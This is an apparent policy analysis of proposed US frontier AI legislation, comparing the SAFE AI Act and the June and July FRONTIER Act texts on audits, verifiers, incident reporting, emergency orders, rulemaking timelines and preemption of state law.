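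The SAFE AI Act would delegate the most. CAISI could require companies to state limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow, stay within those limits, and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would have enormous economic consequences, so a clear grant of power from Congress would matter a great deal in court.

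### How the July FRONTIER Act divides the work

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to publish a safety report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier.

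The auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough and report at least every six months. A company would choose its own verifier, which could make the verifier reluctant to upset the company. To counter this, the commerce department's under secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved too dangerous.

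Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, and a popular model could easily bring benefits worth more than that. Read this way, the standard would permit risks that many people would find unacceptable.

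The incident rules look stronger. A critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a model, even if nobody is hurt, and companies must also report incidents involving models they use only internally. The break-in at Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold, would probably have qualified. But the bill does not define loss of control, so companies could argue about borderline cases.

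The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could request a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts.

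An order to stop a model is useful only if the company can comply. In July, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate bill that would require the most powerful developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

### Detail or delegation

Detailed statutory duties are hard to repeal but soon become outdated. Broad delegation lets agencies update the rules, but leaves those rules open to court challenges and reversal by the next president. The July FRONTIER Act is designed to limit both risks. It puts its central duties in the statute and grants rulemaking powers specific enough that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls them "narrow".

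| Risk | Clause that lowers it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court finds that Congress never authorised a rule | Explicit power to set standards for frameworks and license verifiers | Rules must stay within those limits |
| The agency never writes the rules | Three sets of rules due within 180 days | No penalty for missing the deadline |
| The rules go out of date | Review of framework standards every year and of thresholds every two years | The agency can raise thresholds but not lower them |
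| A danger appears before the rules are ready | Emergency orders | The secretary may choose not to issue one |
| The federal government stops enforcing the law | State attorneys general can sue developers for penalties | A federal lawsuit over the same violation puts the state's on hold |

State lawsuits are the most valuable of these protections. When Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, nobody else could. Under the FRONTIER Act, California or New York could sue a company that had not published its framework, even if the White House had no interest in enforcement. But states could not enforce an emergency order.

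The one-way threshold is a serious flaw. Suppose that each year better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given ability. A dangerous model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2027 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ by 2030, an eighth as much, and the law would no longer cover it. The bill requires the under secretary to consider such advances, but only Congress could lower the threshold. Congress could easily fix this by replacing the word "increase" with "adjust" in the bill.

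The verification duty depends even more on the agency. It begins a year after the under secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on a client, so the under secretary could keep it from ever starting by licensing no one. Setting a start date in the statute, along with a temporary way to approve verifiers, would prevent this.

The bill also does little to establish or fund the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the under secretary's post exists only because of one line in the bill's definitions. The bill authorises no budget for the office, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers. The June draft, by contrast, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section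 Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The office would need staff from the first week because it would have only six months to write three major rules.

### A timeline to January 2029

Even a well-drafted law could fail because of its timing. The table compares the 18-month delay in the SAFE draft with the July FRONTIER Act's deadlines, assuming the president signs a bill on July 1, 2027.

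| Date | With an 18-month delay | With the FRONTIER Act's deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Bill becomes law | Bill becomes law |
| December 28, 2027 | Agency still preparing | First rules due |
| July 1, 2028 | Agency still preparing | Frameworks and audits due |
| About August 1, 2028 | Congressional Review Act lookback probably begins | Lookback probably begins |
| November 7, 2028 | Presidential election | Presidential election |
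| January 1, 2029 | Most duties begin | Frameworks have been in use for six months |
| January 20, 2029 | New president takes office | New president takes office |

With the longer delay, developers' main duties would begin 19 days before the inauguration. An agency that used most of the 18 months would finish its rules in late 2028, inside the lookback period, so the new Congress and president could cancel them. The agency would have about 13 months to finish safely before August, which is less time than even the fastest agency in GAO's sample took on average.

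The FRONTIER Act's deadlines leave more room for delay. An agency could miss the first by seven months and still finish before the lookback period. But the verification duty would probably start late. If the under secretary licensed the first verifier in July 2028, companies would have until July 2029 to hire one, and by then a new president could have replaced the under secretary.

Congress can use the Congressional Review Act to cancel rules, but not the statute behind them. If it cancelled the FRONTIER Act's minimum standards, companies would still have to publish frameworks, undergo audits and report incidents. Under the SAFE draft, the safety standards would be agency rules, so cancelling them would remove the main requirement a model had to meet, though the liability provisions and the secretary's emergency powers would remain.

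When Congress cancels a rule that had a statutory deadline, the Review Act gives the agency another year to issue a replacement. But if the statute required something close to the cancelled rule, the bar on similar rules would make it hard for the agency to comply with the statute.

Congress could reduce this risk in several ways. It could set basic safety standards in the statute that apply until the agency replaces them. It could exempt the first AI rules from the Review Act, which already exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Or it could act sooner, though a bill with an 18-month delay would have to become law by February 1, 2027, to take effect before the lookback period. That is less than a month after the new Congress meets, so shortening the delay is more realistic.

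### Objections from industry

AI companies have mainly asked for a single national standard. In June OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress would copy the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the state versions. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that preemption in the June draft was also meant to avoid fragmented rules.

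The three state laws are similar, and a company with billions in revenue can afford to comply with all of them, even though their different definitions and reporting forms cost money. The objection to differing state laws will be stronger if states begin to require conflicting tests, which could happen as California moves towards mandatory standards.

Developers also have reason to fear a power to block models, since an official could stop a safe one by mistake or for political reasons. The July bill requires written reasons and lets a company challenge a final order in court, but judges could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims. A company might therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a court hears its case. That loss seems acceptable if the alternative is a real risk of mass casualties, though the bill could reasonably compensate companies when an order turns out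 to have no basis.

The same section would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over a ban imposed any other way, and in that respect it would be better protected than it is now.

### Objections from safety groups

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July text "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he noted that it had flaws. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the text gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had barred companies from retaliating against whistleblowers and offered double back pay to employees whose companies did. Without such protections, the government would depend heavily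 on companies and their auditors to learn about problems.

Dropping whistleblower protections from the FRONTIER Act is a poor way to win votes, because they place little burden on companies that don't retaliate. Supporters can reply that a narrower bill is easier to pass. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Congress needed one that could "actually pass" and called it only a first step, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

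Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the newest bills but call 18 months "a very, very long wait". Not every duty needs that long. Companies could start reporting incidents within weeks, since the government would only need a secure way to receive the reports. For other duties, the usual defence of a delay is that an agency needs time to hire evaluators and take comments, and that a rushed rule may fail in court, as the FDA's first rule on drug trials did.

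### Objections from defenders of state law

Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, also called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

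Trahan's office replied that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards belong at the federal level, and that state attorneys general would still enforce them. The sponsors also narrowed the override of state law in July. The June draft would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The July version covers only catastrophic risks, so it would probably have left that law in place.

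The June override, however, would have expired after three years, while the July one has no end date. The July override also has no delayed start, so states might immediately lose the power to enforce their laws, up to a year before companies had to publish a federal framework. The size of this gap is uncertain because the bill bars only "new" obligations. A judge might decide that the bar does not apply to SB 53, even though the sponsors' summary names it as a target.

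The newest texts avoid the problem by letting states go further. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling." This approach makes a federal law safer to pass, because state laws would remain in force if a future administration neglected it. But it also leaves out the concession that many Republicans want most, and SAFE has only one Republican sponsor so far.

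Congress could compromise by overriding a state's rule only while an equivalent federal rule is in force. Companies would get a single standard, and the state's rule would apply again if Congress cancelled the federal rule or a court struck it down. The law would also need to cover a federal rule that officials leave in place but don't enforce, perhaps by letting a state ask a court to restore its own rule.
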